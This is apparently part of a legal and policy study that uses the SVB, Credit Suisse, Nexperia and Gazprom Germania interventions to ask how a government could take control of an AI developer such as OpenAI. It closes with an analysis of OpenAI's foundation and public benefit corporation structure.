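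The transfer ended the rights of the previous shareholder, the Californian bank, and the Bank of England also wrote down the capital instruments that bank held in its subsidiary. The FDIC was by then the Californian bank's receiver, so a British decision took an asset out of an American receivership. The two authorities cooperated, and SVB UK might have been worth little by the Monday anyway, but the FDIC's ownership of the shares did not give it the final decision over the subsidiary.

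Four days later the parent filed for Chapter 11, the ordinary American procedure for reorganising a bankrupt company. Three companies in one group had now gone through three different procedures:

| Procedure | Company | Within reach | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDIC receivership, 10 March | Silicon Valley Bank | Deposits, loans, staff, computer systems | The parent, and British decisions about SVB UK |
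| Bank of England share transfer, 13 March | SVB UK | All its shares and the capital instruments its parent bank held | The technology in California on which it relied |
| Chapter 11 bankruptcy, 17 March | SVB Financial Group | The parent's cash claims, an investment bank, a venture fund business | The bank itself |

The result resembled multiple entry, although nobody had organised the group for it. SVB UK relied on the Californian bank for its technology and could not have survived alone. The sale worked because HSBC already had the systems and money to run a bank. A local subsidiary of an AI developer would be harder to sell, because far fewer companies could host a frontier model than could take over a small bank.

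### The parent's claim for $1.9 billion

When the FDIC took over Silicon Valley Bank, its parent, SVB Financial Group, lost its main business but continued to exist as a legal entity. The parent still had directors, lawyers and creditors seeking repayment, as well as about $2 billion on deposit at the bank.

When the authorities promised on 12 March that all depositors would have access to their money, the parent assumed that this included its own deposits. After it withdrew a small part, the FDIC blocked the account and moved the remaining $1.9 billion or so from the bridge bank to the receivership. The parent sued in July 2023, arguing that it was a depositor like any other. The FDIC argued that it had claims against the parent over the bank's failure and could hold the money to offset them.

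Each side had a statute to support its position. Bankruptcy law generally stops creditors from taking a bankrupt company's property, while banking law bars courts from restraining the FDIC in its work as receiver. In 2025 a trust acting for the parent's creditors was still pursuing the claim in a federal court in California.

The excluded parent's lawsuit added expense but didn't prevent the FDIC from selling the bank, which took 16 days. The sale could go ahead only because a statute kept the courts out of it. A government that entered an AI developer at its operating company under a more general law would have less protection. A parent, foundation or large investor left outside could ask a judge to suspend the takeover, and could claim licence fees or the return of copies for years afterwards.

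### The plan for Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was structured for single entry. A listed holding company, Credit Suisse Group AG, owned all of Credit Suisse AG, the main international bank. That bank owned most of the foreign subsidiaries and a separate Swiss bank, which handled domestic deposits, loans and payments. The group had more than 1,100 companies. The holding company had issued the bonds that would absorb losses, and FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) identifies it as the single point of entry. Only FINMA would have had to open formal proceedings.

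The plan had three parts. First, FINMA would have cancelled all the shares and written off the bank's Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a risky kind of debt that counts towards a bank's capital. It would also have converted the holding company's remaining loss-absorbing bonds, worth over CHF 50 billion, into new shares. Together these steps would have raised the group's capital by about CHF 73 billion. Its main capital ratio would have been about 44 per cent when it reopened on Monday 20 March, roughly three times the ratio it reported for the end of 2022.

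Under the second part, Credit Suisse would have sold or closed most of its investment bank and concentrated on Swiss banking and wealth management. Under the last part, FINMA would have replaced only the chair of the holding company's board, for whom a recruitment firm had already found a successor. The other directors and the executives would have stayed for a time. FINMA would also have suspended the shareholders' rights and appointed an agent to supervise the restructuring.

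FINMA intended to control Credit Suisse, a group with 50,000 employees, by changing one director, suspending votes and installing a supervisor at its holding company alone. This was plausible because the holding company held nearly all the votes in the companies below it.

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, began detailed preparations for restructuring Credit Suisse in the summer of 2022 and accelerated them after customers withdrew up to CHF 15 billion a day that October. In November it rehearsed the valuation with some 70 officials from other authorities, and by early February it had finished about 90 per cent of the documents. Early on Saturday 18 March 2023 it sent English translations to its main foreign counterparts, who told FINMA late that evening that they saw no obstacle to the restructuring in their own countries.

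Even with a single point of entry, the operation was subject to US law because many of the bondholders were American. Turning their bonds into shares counts as a sale of securities, which requires either registration or an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its lawyers' opinion that one applied. The commission's staff also thought that a bank would struggle to compile the necessary disclosures over a weekend. FINMA expected its approach to comply with US law, but conceded that some legal problems would have remained after the takeover.

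The plan also would not have supplied the cash Credit Suisse needed, because converting bonds into shares reduces what a bank owes but brings in no money. The bank's capital was above the legal minimum throughout, and its immediate problem was that customers were withdrawing their deposits. Officials would have needed to lend it up to CHF 100 billion with a government guarantee. Switzerland had only a draft law for such lending until the government adopted the powers by emergency decree on 16 March, three days before the decision.

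### The merger with UBS

SVB's failure had made investors nervous about weak banks everywhere, and on 15 March Credit Suisse's largest shareholder ruled out putting in more money. Customers began withdrawing again. By Sunday 19 March FINMA considered the bank no longer viable, because it was running out of cash.

The Swiss authorities had four options: a merger with UBS, the restructuring, nationalisation, or bankruptcy for the group with the Swiss bank kept open. Nationalisation under emergency law would have made the Swiss state the sole shareholder, and it would have had to manage a global bank and bear all its risks. The government considered this again over the weekend and rejected it. UBS and Credit Suisse agreed to merge that Sunday.

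The terms were generous to UBS, which paid Credit Suisse's shareholders CHF 3 billion in its own shares. The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets once UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion, and the Swiss National Bank offered two lending facilities of up to CHF 100 billion each. An emergency decree denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal.

FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, about CHF 16 billion in face value. The bond contracts allowed this if the bank received state support. The order upset many investors because bondholders normally lose money only after shareholders have lost everything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders kept CHF 3 billion. The restructuring would have wiped out both groups. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court held in a partial ruling that FINMA's order had no sufficient legal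 basis, and FINMA announced an appeal. The merger avoided the uncertainties of using a new procedure in March 2023, but it also involved legal uncertainties.

FINMA gave several reasons for preferring the merger. It regarded a private deal as generally more proportionate than a state order. It expected customers to trust a bank owned by UBS, but thought they might not trust a restructured Credit Suisse on its own, however much capital it had. No country had restructured a global bank in this way, and the markets were already unsettled. A failed restructuring would have left bankruptcy as the only option, whereas if the merger failed, the holding company's loss-absorbing bonds could still have protected other creditors.

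This last reason is probably the strongest. Officials could attempt a merger first and still restructure later, but they could not undo a conversion of more than CHF 50 billion of bonds. Swiss law also allowed a third option, a transfer to a buyer within resolution. The Financial Stability Board pointed out that this could have wiped out the shareholders and imposed a smaller loss on the bondholders. FINMA had not planned for such a transfer, partly because the tool had been designed for smaller banks.

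### Would single entry have worked?

The Financial Stability Board reviewed the case and concluded that the authorities could have carried out the plan that weekend. Foreign authorities confirmed that they had been ready to support it. The Board rejected the view that the episode proved the international framework unworkable, and noted that a successful restructuring could have shown markets that the framework worked. It also listed improvements, including reliable public lending, better preparation for foreign securities law, and plans that combine several tools.

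These findings are good evidence that the paperwork was ready, but weaker evidence that customers would have stopped withdrawing money on the Monday, which no review could establish afterwards. The Board had also written the framework it was assessing, and it consulted the authorities whose decisions it reviewed. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) quotes an unnamed person familiar with the review's preparation as saying that resolution worked on paper but proved difficult in practice. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) notes that, a few months before the rescue, FINMA had given Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning.

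FINMA agreed that the restructuring was a valid alternative and wrote that it would have ordered the restructuring if the banks had not reached agreement on the Sunday afternoon, but it was less confident about the result.

The parliamentary inquiry published its findings on 20 December 2024. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, the inquiry confirmed that the merger was preferable to the alternatives. Wenger (2025) reports in *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle* that the inquiry credited the merger with helping to prevent a global financial crisis. The inquiry blamed the bank's management for the failure but thought the authorities should have recognised the danger sooner. Its preference for the merger does not imply that single entry would have failed, so its verdict is compatible with the Financial Stability Board's.

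The disagreement is about how much damage converting the bonds would have done elsewhere. The Swiss National Bank and the finance ministry feared a global crisis. But the Financial Stability Board interviewed 13 large international investors, who said that the market had expected officials to put Credit Suisse into resolution and impose losses on its bondholders, and who saw the bank's troubles as specific to it. A separate Swiss panel, the Expert Group on Banking Stability, interviewed foreign authorities and private institutions, most of which also thought the danger of a global crisis was much smaller than the Swiss officials did. These interviews took place after the merger had calmed the markets, when a bail-in may have seemed less frightening than it would have on 19 March.

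The merger left Switzerland with one global bank. finews.asia's *Financial Market Experts Want Finma to Have More Power* reports the expert group's warning that a similar merger would not be possible if UBS failed, because Switzerland has no other large bank to merge it with. The outcome of the next crisis would therefore depend far more on the restructuring plan.

Swiss reforms have aimed to make that plan more reliable. FINMA wanted the public lending guarantee written into ordinary law so that officials would not need another emergency decree. It also criticized the capital position of Credit Suisse AG, the company in the middle of the group, which it called the weakest link. Swiss law had obliged FINMA to relax that company's standalone capital requirements, so the company financed part of its foreign subsidiaries with debt. When the subsidiaries lost value, the company's capital fell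 at the worst time.

In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS's main bank should back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with its own capital. Suppose a bank invests 50 in a foreign subsidiary, using 30 of its own capital and 20 of borrowed money. If the subsidiary becomes worthless, the bank must find another 20 of capital to cover the loss. Under the proposal the bank would already hold the full 50 in capital, so it could sell or abandon the subsidiary without endangering itself. UBS has objected to the cost.

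### Whether officials will use an untested plan

Zhang, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that these failures show a flaw in the whole approach. He argues that during a panic, when a mistake could put millions out of work, officials will almost always choose a method that has worked before over an untested one. They also can't tell at first whether the trouble is confined to one bank. SVB had an unusual business, but rising interest rates had reduced the value of every bank's bonds, and its customers' withdrawals soon made depositors elsewhere wonder whether their own bank was next. Meanwhile, wealthy and well-connected depositors were publicly demanding a rescue.

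Zhang also objects that a procedure for one company cannot calm a panic about all of them, whereas deposit insurance and emergency lending can because they cover the whole system. The objection fits the American case better than the Swiss one, since he regards the Swiss panic as confined to Credit Suisse.

He writes that American regulators threw out the resolution playbook, but the Financial Stability Board says that they resolved SVB and two other regional banks effectively with existing powers. Much of this disagreement is about wording. The FDIC did take over the bank, remove its directors and leave its shareholders with nothing, but it abandoned the part of the plan that would have imposed losses on large depositors. The case suggests that officials will seize a failing company during a panic but will hesitate to impose losses on its customers.

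The Swiss case supports him more strongly, because FINMA had spent months on the plan and cited the lack of precedent as a reason not to use it. But Swiss officials were willing to improvise when a strong buyer was available. To complete the merger, they suspended shareholders' votes by decree and lent on unusual terms, and a court later ruled against one of their main orders. SVB had no buyer on the Friday it failed, and US officials put it into receivership. Two cases can't settle whether the presence of a buyer or the fear of a new procedure mattered more.

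Single entry has neither failed nor succeeded at a global bank, because no authority has yet tried it on one. Each time officials avoid it, the next officials have no more experience to draw on. Zhang proposes lowering the size at which the American regime applies from $250 billion of assets to around $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 banking groups. Regulators could then learn on failures that would not threaten the whole economy. As evidence that experience helps, he notes that the Federal Reserve took nine months to set up six emergency lending programmes in the 2008 crisis but launched thirteen in two months in 2020, when it could copy its earlier designs. He doubts that Congress will act, and he thinks Switzerland has lost its chance because only UBS remains.

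Governments have fewer chances to practice taking over AI developers than banks, because small banks fail every year and there are only a few frontier developers. A government could instead rehearse, as FINMA did with its valuation exercise, by asking a developer and its cloud partners to show that they can isolate every copy of a model when an official tells them to.

### Choosing an entry point in advance

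FINMA had assumed it would have two to four weeks of warning before a bank failed. In March 2023 it had a few days, and the FDIC had about one. An authority that waits until a crisis to look for the right company will probably enter at whichever company existing law allows, as the FDIC did. With an AI developer, that might be the wrong company, and the developer could copy the model's weights abroad before officials found the right one.

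Choosing a company in advance does not commit officials to entering it. The Bank of England changed its plan for SVB UK within a weekend, and FINMA set aside months of work in an afternoon. In both cases officials still had their preparation, including the valuations, the draft orders and the foreign officials who already knew whom to call. FINMA believes that its finished restructuring order gave Credit Suisse a strong incentive to accept the merger, because the alternative was worse for its shareholders and its chair. A government with a credible order ready for an AI developer might likewise get an agreement without signing the order.

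The Swiss plan also shows that a good entry point may not supply everything a company needs. FINMA had chosen the company that could absorb the losses, but the plan still depended on the National Bank for cash. An AI developer's new board would similarly depend on its suppliers of computing power, so a plan should also name the law that would let officials keep the data centres running.

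## Nexperia: the Dutch government's order against a Chinese-owned chipmaker

In September 2025 the Dutch economics minister intervened in Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker based in Nijmegen, because he believed that its Chinese chief executive was moving the business out of Europe. Unlike Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse when officials stepped in, Nexperia was not running out of cash, and it was shipping more than 110 billion components a year. Within a week of his intervention, a Dutch court had also taken away the Chinese owner's votes. The people now in charge in Nijmegen had full legal control of the group, but they lost its Chinese factory within the month and had not recovered it by November 2026.

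### A chain that starts and ends in China

Nexperia grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than CNY 30 billion, or about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The group is a chain of companies:

1. Wingtech Technology trades on the Shanghai stock exchange. Its founder, Zhang Xuezheng, controls it.
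2. Yuching Holding, a Hong Kong company, holds Wingtech's Nexperia shares.
3. Nexperia Holding B.V. is the Dutch holding company. (A B.V. is a Dutch private limited company.)
4. Nexperia B.V., also Dutch, runs the worldwide business from Nijmegen.
5. Subsidiaries in Europe and Asia own the factories. One of them, Nexperia Semiconductor (China), has its main plant in Dongguan.

Zhang was also Nexperia's chief executive and sat on the boards of the Dutch companies, so before the intervention he held power at nearly every level.

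Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain make most of its silicon wafers. Its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them.

### The minister's order

Vincent Karremans, the minister, issued his order on 30 September 2025 and explained it two weeks later in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He wrote that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned and that had no connection to Nexperia. In a second letter, on 19 November, the ministry added that there had been plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved.

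The day before the order, the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a firm on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that had included Wingtech since December 2024. Karremans denied acting on behalf of any other country. His ministry had been discussing economic security with Nexperia since late 2023, which gives his denial some support, although American pressure was plainly part of the background.

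The legal basis was the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. It lets a minister give a company orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the company would need the government's approval for up to a year for strategic decisions such as relocating parts of the company or dismissing executives. Karremans wrote that ordinary production and exports, which the order allowed, had to continue.

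The minister insisted that this was not a takeover. The order gave him a veto over the Nexperia group, meaning the two Dutch companies and, by Wingtech's count, 30 entities worldwide. It did not bind Wingtech or Yuching, and he stressed that it was not aimed at Zhang personally. It also did not let him appoint anybody. If it had been the only measure, Zhang would have stayed chief executive and the minister would have had to spot and veto harmful decisions one by one.

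### The court's measures

On 1 October three Nexperia executives asked the Enterprise Chamber to investigate the company. They were the head of legal affairs, the finance chief and the operations chief, according to Yicai Global's *Nexperia Execs Seek Court Order to Shift Wingtech's Control of Dutch Unit*. The chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, can examine how a Dutch company is run and take temporary measures in the meantime. It took its first decisions on 1 October and ruled again on 7 October after an emergency hearing.

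The court suspended Zhang as a director and appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote. It also transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of a later ruling, this was not expropriation. Yuching still owns the shares but has lost its voting majority while the case lasts. The share it kept lets it attend shareholder meetings and see shareholder information.

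The two instruments did different things:

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 30 September 2025 | 1 and 7 October 2025 |
| Companies bound | Nexperia Holding B.V., Nexperia B.V. and their subsidiaries | Nexperia Holding B.V. and Nexperia B.V., including Yuching's votes in them |
| Effect | The minister could block changes | New people ran the companies and cast the votes |
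| Purpose | Europe's supply of chips | Nexperia's own interests |
| November 2026 | Suspended for a year | Still in force |

How separate the minister's order and the court's measures were is disputed. The Dutch government says it neither decided on the court's measures nor bears responsibility for them, and the court stated in February 2026 that the minister's order played no role in its ruling. But the same conduct by Zhang prompted both, and the Dutch state joined the court case as an interested party. Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in November 2025. According to Just Auto, Wingtech complained that the first decisions took a single day, that the judges had not heard its side, and that the state's involvement was improper.

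The legal separation looks genuine, since the petition came from inside the company and the court had its own grounds, including a conflict of interest and threats to dismiss European managers. But the government got something from the court that the 1952 Act could not give it because three executives were willing to act, which a government cannot count on at every company.

In bank resolution terms, this was a single point of entry. Dutch authorities acted only on the Dutch companies in the middle of the ownership chain, not on the owner above them or the factories below.

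### The factory breaks away

China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Licensing delays caused shortages, and Honda was among the carmakers that had to halt some production.

On 18 October Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff on WeChat to take orders only from the domestic company and to reject directives from abroad, according to Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). Headquarters in Nijmegen responded on 29 October by announcing that it had stopped supplying wafers directly to the Chinese plant, which it accused of refusing to pay for them. The Chinese unit blamed headquarters for the interruption. Headquarters replied that the plant had enough wafers and finished products in stock, and that any failure to deliver was therefore the local managers' fault (Caixin, 2025).

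On 1 November Washington and Beijing made public an agreement under which China would let chip exports resume, and the United States suspended its 50 per cent ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. He cited China's export permissions, the talks with Beijing and the lack of any sign that the group was continuing the conduct that had worried him. He kept only the requirement that Nexperia tell him about movements of equipment and knowledge between its sites.

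He could suspend the veto without returning control of the group to Zhang because the court's measures remained in force. But the concession did not bring the Dongguan plant back under Dutch management, because the plant's managers also objected to the court's measures.

### Why the votes did not reach Dongguan

On paper, the administrator votes the holding company's shares, the holding company controls Nexperia B.V., and Nexperia B.V., as a shareholder, can replace the managers of its Chinese subsidiaries. But each step inside China needs someone there to carry it out.

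A Chinese company has a registered legal representative, an individual who can act in its name. Nexperia's Chinese unit told employees they could disregard any instruction this person had not authorised, DIGITIMES reported. When Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen dismissed a sales vice-president, John Chang, the unit refused to accept the dismissal, saying it broke local company and labour law. That argument may have been weak, but a Chinese court, not a Dutch one, would have to rule on it.

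Control also depended on company seals, which Chinese firms stamp on contracts and official forms. Whoever physically holds a seal can usually commit the company. Nexperia accused the local managers of misappropriating the seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. The local entity also promised to pay the wages. The head office in Nijmegen therefore could not control the plant's income or its workforce, and employees in Dongguan who obeyed the Dutch managers would have been defying the people who paid them.

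Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines are also foreign subsidiaries, but they kept working with headquarters throughout, so foreign law and distance alone do not explain the break in Dongguan. Unlike those plants, Dongguan had local managers with a rival owner to follow and a government that took that owner's side.

Headquarters still had some leverage, because the Chinese plant used its wafers and computer systems. On 3 March 2026 it disabled the accounts of every employee in China, cutting off their access to Office 365 and to SAP, which companies use to manage orders, stock and finances. This disrupted some production, but Caixin's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026) suggests that most operations had resumed by 6 March. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* describes the Chinese subsidiary as making its own 12-inch wafers.

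Karremans had told parliament that the European and Asian halves of production could not exist without each other, and he treated this dependence as protection for Europe's supply. That protection lasted only while neither side had a substitute. The Chinese plant looked for other sources of wafers, while the Nijmegen headquarters added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. By October 2026, Nexperia was complaining that it had received no substantive answer to its requests for its own Chinese subsidiaries' financial data (Evertiq, *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response*, 2026).

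The intervention partly achieved the minister's aim of keeping production and know-how in Europe. The European factories stayed open under managers who wanted them there, but Nexperia lost the Chinese part of its business and carmakers faced several weeks of chip shortages. The minister briefed the most closely involved European governments once he had decided to act, but he was still negotiating with Beijing weeks after the plant had stopped following instructions. FINMA, by contrast, had sounded out foreign authorities before the Credit Suisse decision. Beijing probably would not have agreed in advance, though, and asking would have warned Zhang.

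### Rival courts in 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia Holding B.V. and Nexperia B.V. and kept its measures in place. Investigators will report to the court, which can then decide whether there was mismanagement. So far the court has found valid reasons to doubt how Zhang ran the company, but not mismanagement. His lawyers describe him as a businessman steering the company through geopolitical trouble.

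In May, Wingtech also sued Nexperia and its management in Dongguan, seeking CNY 8 billion and the return of control. In August the Dongguan court froze CNY 2.14 billion of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business ITEC, together with their shares in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia replied that it had no control over these subsidiaries and that they played no part in its current operations. On 2 November the same court barred six respondents from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries or disposing of specified intellectual property, according to the Chinese state-media outlet Global Times (*Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

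Nexperia had meanwhile started its own claim in Amsterdam. It wants $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese subsidiaries, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain in China.

The Enterprise Chamber then addressed different parties, and its ruling of 11 November 2026 imposes duties on Wingtech, Yuching, Nexperia's Chinese unit, Zhang and individual Wingtech leaders. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) lists the terms, based partly on Wingtech's stock exchange filings. Wingtech had seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, one of which was for all the shares in Nexperia B.V. free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Wingtech may not use the Dongguan order of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling assets or intellectual property. Most breaches carry a penalty of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in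 total.

After 13 months, the intervention had spread from the two Dutch companies to the owners above them and the subsidiary below. It is unclear whether extending it will work. Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China. The fines probably matter more than the commands, because Wingtech's Nexperia shares are in the Netherlands, where a Dutch court could enforce the fines against them.

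A formal split is the likely outcome, although the parties describe it differently. Wingtech told investors on 4 November that the court-appointed officials had proposed a "Two Circles" structure, under which it would keep the Chinese companies while outside investors took control of the rest and left it a minority stake. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials deny that they are seeking to divide the company or currently preparing to sell a majority, but they are asking investors about both majority and minority stakes. They also argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the business, because several countries are introducing export controls and other measures that would harm it. If the Two Circles plan went through, it would formalise a division that has existed in practice since October 2025.

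### Gazprom Germania

Three years earlier, Germany had intervened at a similar level of a foreign-owned group. The Russian gas producer Gazprom owned a group of businesses that traded and stored gas, mostly in Germany and elsewhere in Europe, through a Berlin holding company called Gazprom Germania. Weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Gazprom tried to transfer the holding company to an obscure new owner, who ordered its liquidation. On 4 April the German economics ministry made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy networks, its trustee. The agency could cast the shareholder's votes, dismiss managers and give instructions, so a single legal instrument gave it control of the company, which Karremans lacked, as well as the veto that he had.

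The trustee could direct the subsidiaries because the important ones were in Germany or friendly countries and no rival owner could protect managers who disobeyed. But the trustee could not control the gas supply. In May 2022 Russia banned dealings with 31 companies, most of them in the Gazprom Germania group, and they had to replace Russian supplies at far higher prices. Germany lent Gazprom Germania nearly €10 billion and nationalised it that November.

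The Dutch lost a subsidiary and the Germans a supplier, in each case because of a foreign government that the entry point did not cover. A government that took over an AI developer could suffer either loss if a foreign office of the company refused to obey or a foreign state cut off the developer's chips or data centre.

### Copies instead of factories

Some of what happened at Nexperia would apply directly to an AI group. If a foreign subsidiary employs the researchers or hosts a model, controlling the parent's board may not be enough to control the subsidiary once the local government backs the local staff. The question would arise at Google DeepMind, which has British staff and is subject to British law but has an American parent. An investor or cloud partner with its own claim to the model could give managers somebody else to follow, as Wingtech did in Dongguan.

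At an AI developer, access keys would play the role that company seals played at Nexperia, except that headquarters can often cancel keys remotely. When Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen shut off its Chinese employees' accounts, the Dongguan plant still had its machines. A foreign office that reached a model only through the parent's servers would lose access the same day. If it had the weights on chips in its own country, it could keep operating much as the Dongguan plant did.

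On its own, the kind of order the Dutch minister used would work poorly for AI. Moving a factory takes months and leaves traces, so a minister with a veto has a chance of noticing in time. Copying a file of weights may take hours, and the original stays where it was, so people at the old site might not notice. An order forbidding the transfer of a model would need technical limits on copying and official access to the access logs. For an AI developer, a duty to report movements, like the one Karremans left in place, would depend almost entirely on the company's honesty.

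Copying the weights also changes the bargaining. Each side at Nexperia held half of a production process, and the shortages that followed pushed governments to talk within weeks. Two sides that each hold the weights need each other only for the staff and chips required to improve the model. This helps a government that wants to use the model, since it can lose a foreign subsidiary and still have a working copy. A government that wants to stop the model is worse off than the Dutch were, because the copy abroad keeps running.

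The court's share transfer would also be hard to repeat at OpenAI or Anthropic. It worked because Yuching owned every share and shareholder votes decided who sat on the board. Ordinary shares at the two companies may not carry that power.

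## OpenAI: a nonprofit foundation above a public benefit corporation

Taking over the shareholders' votes, as the Dutch court did at Nexperia, would achieve little at OpenAI. Investors and employees own most of OpenAI's shares, but a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors through a class of shares that only it holds. A government that wants to command OpenAI through its owners therefore has to deal with the foundation. The companies that sign contracts with ChatGPT's users are lower in the corporate structure, and OpenAI has not made clear which of them holds the models.

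### From the foundation to the operating companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit called OpenAI, Inc., and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to let the business run itself while the nonprofit did charitable work. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed for the nonprofit to stay in charge, and OpenAI changed its plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI completed the reorganisation, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025.

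The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, sits above OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed the foundation held 26 per cent of the PBC's shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. The PBC has since sold new shares, which reduced everyone's percentage. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, estimates that the foundation held 22.3 per cent after the $122 billion funding round of March 2026, if all the money bought new shares.

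These percentages determine who gets the profits but not who appoints the board. The PBC's certificate of incorporation authorises about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, but only the Class N common shares, which the foundation holds, carry the right to appoint directors. (Anthropic's Class N stock is a different kind of share and carries no vote.)

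Customers contract with other OpenAI companies. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), an American who signs up for ChatGPT contracts with OpenAI OpCo, LLC, a limited liability company in San Francisco. Business customers also contract with OpCo under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), unless they are in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, individual users in those places contract with an Irish company, but British users contract with OpCo.

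| Operating company | Known role |
|---|---|
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC (Delaware) | Contracts with most users and businesses outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland |
| OpenAI Ireland Ltd | Contracts with users, businesses and app developers inside that area |
| OpenAI, LLC | Contracts with other developers who build apps for ChatGPT |

OpCo also deals with officials, and OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* to Congress lists it as the registered lobbyist.

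How OpCo connects to the PBC is less clear. KidzSearch's *File:OpenAI corporate structure.svg*, a diagram of court disclosures, shows a chain from OpenAI Holdings, LLC through OAI Corporation to OpenAI Global, LLC, and also includes OpCo. But the disclosures may predate the recapitalisation, and a wiki diagram is weak evidence for a government order. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) is a better starting point, because OpCo has to name its members (the owners of a limited liability company) on this California form.

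Public documents do not show which company holds the weights or employs the researchers. The recapitalisation agreement with California mentions employees of the PBC, which suggests the PBC is the employer. But the lawyer who signed it for the nonprofit gave his title as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo. The agreement also leaves open the possibility that either the nonprofit or the PBC owns intellectual property. An official with only these documents would have to address an order to every company in the group and any affiliate that holds a copy of the model.

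### What the California agreement gives the foundation

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the fullest public account of the foundation's powers. It is a contract in which the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI's nonprofit. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly the same terms.

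The central commitment is that as long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors and can also remove them. Only the foundation's board can decide to give the shares up. OpenAI adds that the foundation can replace directors at any time, so someone who controlled the foundation's board wouldn't have to wait for their terms to end.

The foundation also has a veto. The PBC needs its written approval to:

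- change the PBC's corporate governance guidelines;
- change the part of the certificate that states the mission;
- complete a deal that counts as a liquidation, or sell material assets of the group;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create shares that carry a vote in electing directors;
- change the certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

The restriction on shares that elect directors has an exception for Class B common stock, which the PBC may issue in acquisitions and may authorise in larger numbers. This suggests that Class B shareholders have some say over directors, probably through votes to remove them.

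These vetoes stop the PBC from weakening the foundation, but they don't let the foundation run the PBC's business. Before October 2025, the nonprofit could manage the for-profit directly. Now it acts mostly through the directors it appoints, with a large exception for safety.

On most questions, the PBC's directors balance the mission against the shareholders' financial interests. On safety and security they may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Investors would therefore find it hard to fault directors who stopped a dangerous model at great expense. The same rule could also help directors resist a government. If they sincerely concluded that handing a model to a particular state would not benefit humanity, the certificate would forbid them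 to weigh the commercial cost of refusing.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and its chair may not sit on the PBC's board, although he can attend its meetings as an observer. The committee can require the PBC to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. A separate contract is supposed to give the committee an effective right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. It is therefore unclear whether the right of approval covers a training run or an internal experiment. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but the agreement mentions halting only releases.

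A less noticed clause could matter more in a takeover. It requires the PBC to give the foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, intellectual property and models. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. New directors at the foundation could use this clause to demand a working copy of a model. The PBC could answer that any access must preserve the value of the intellectual property, and a court might have to decide whether access to a model includes its weights.

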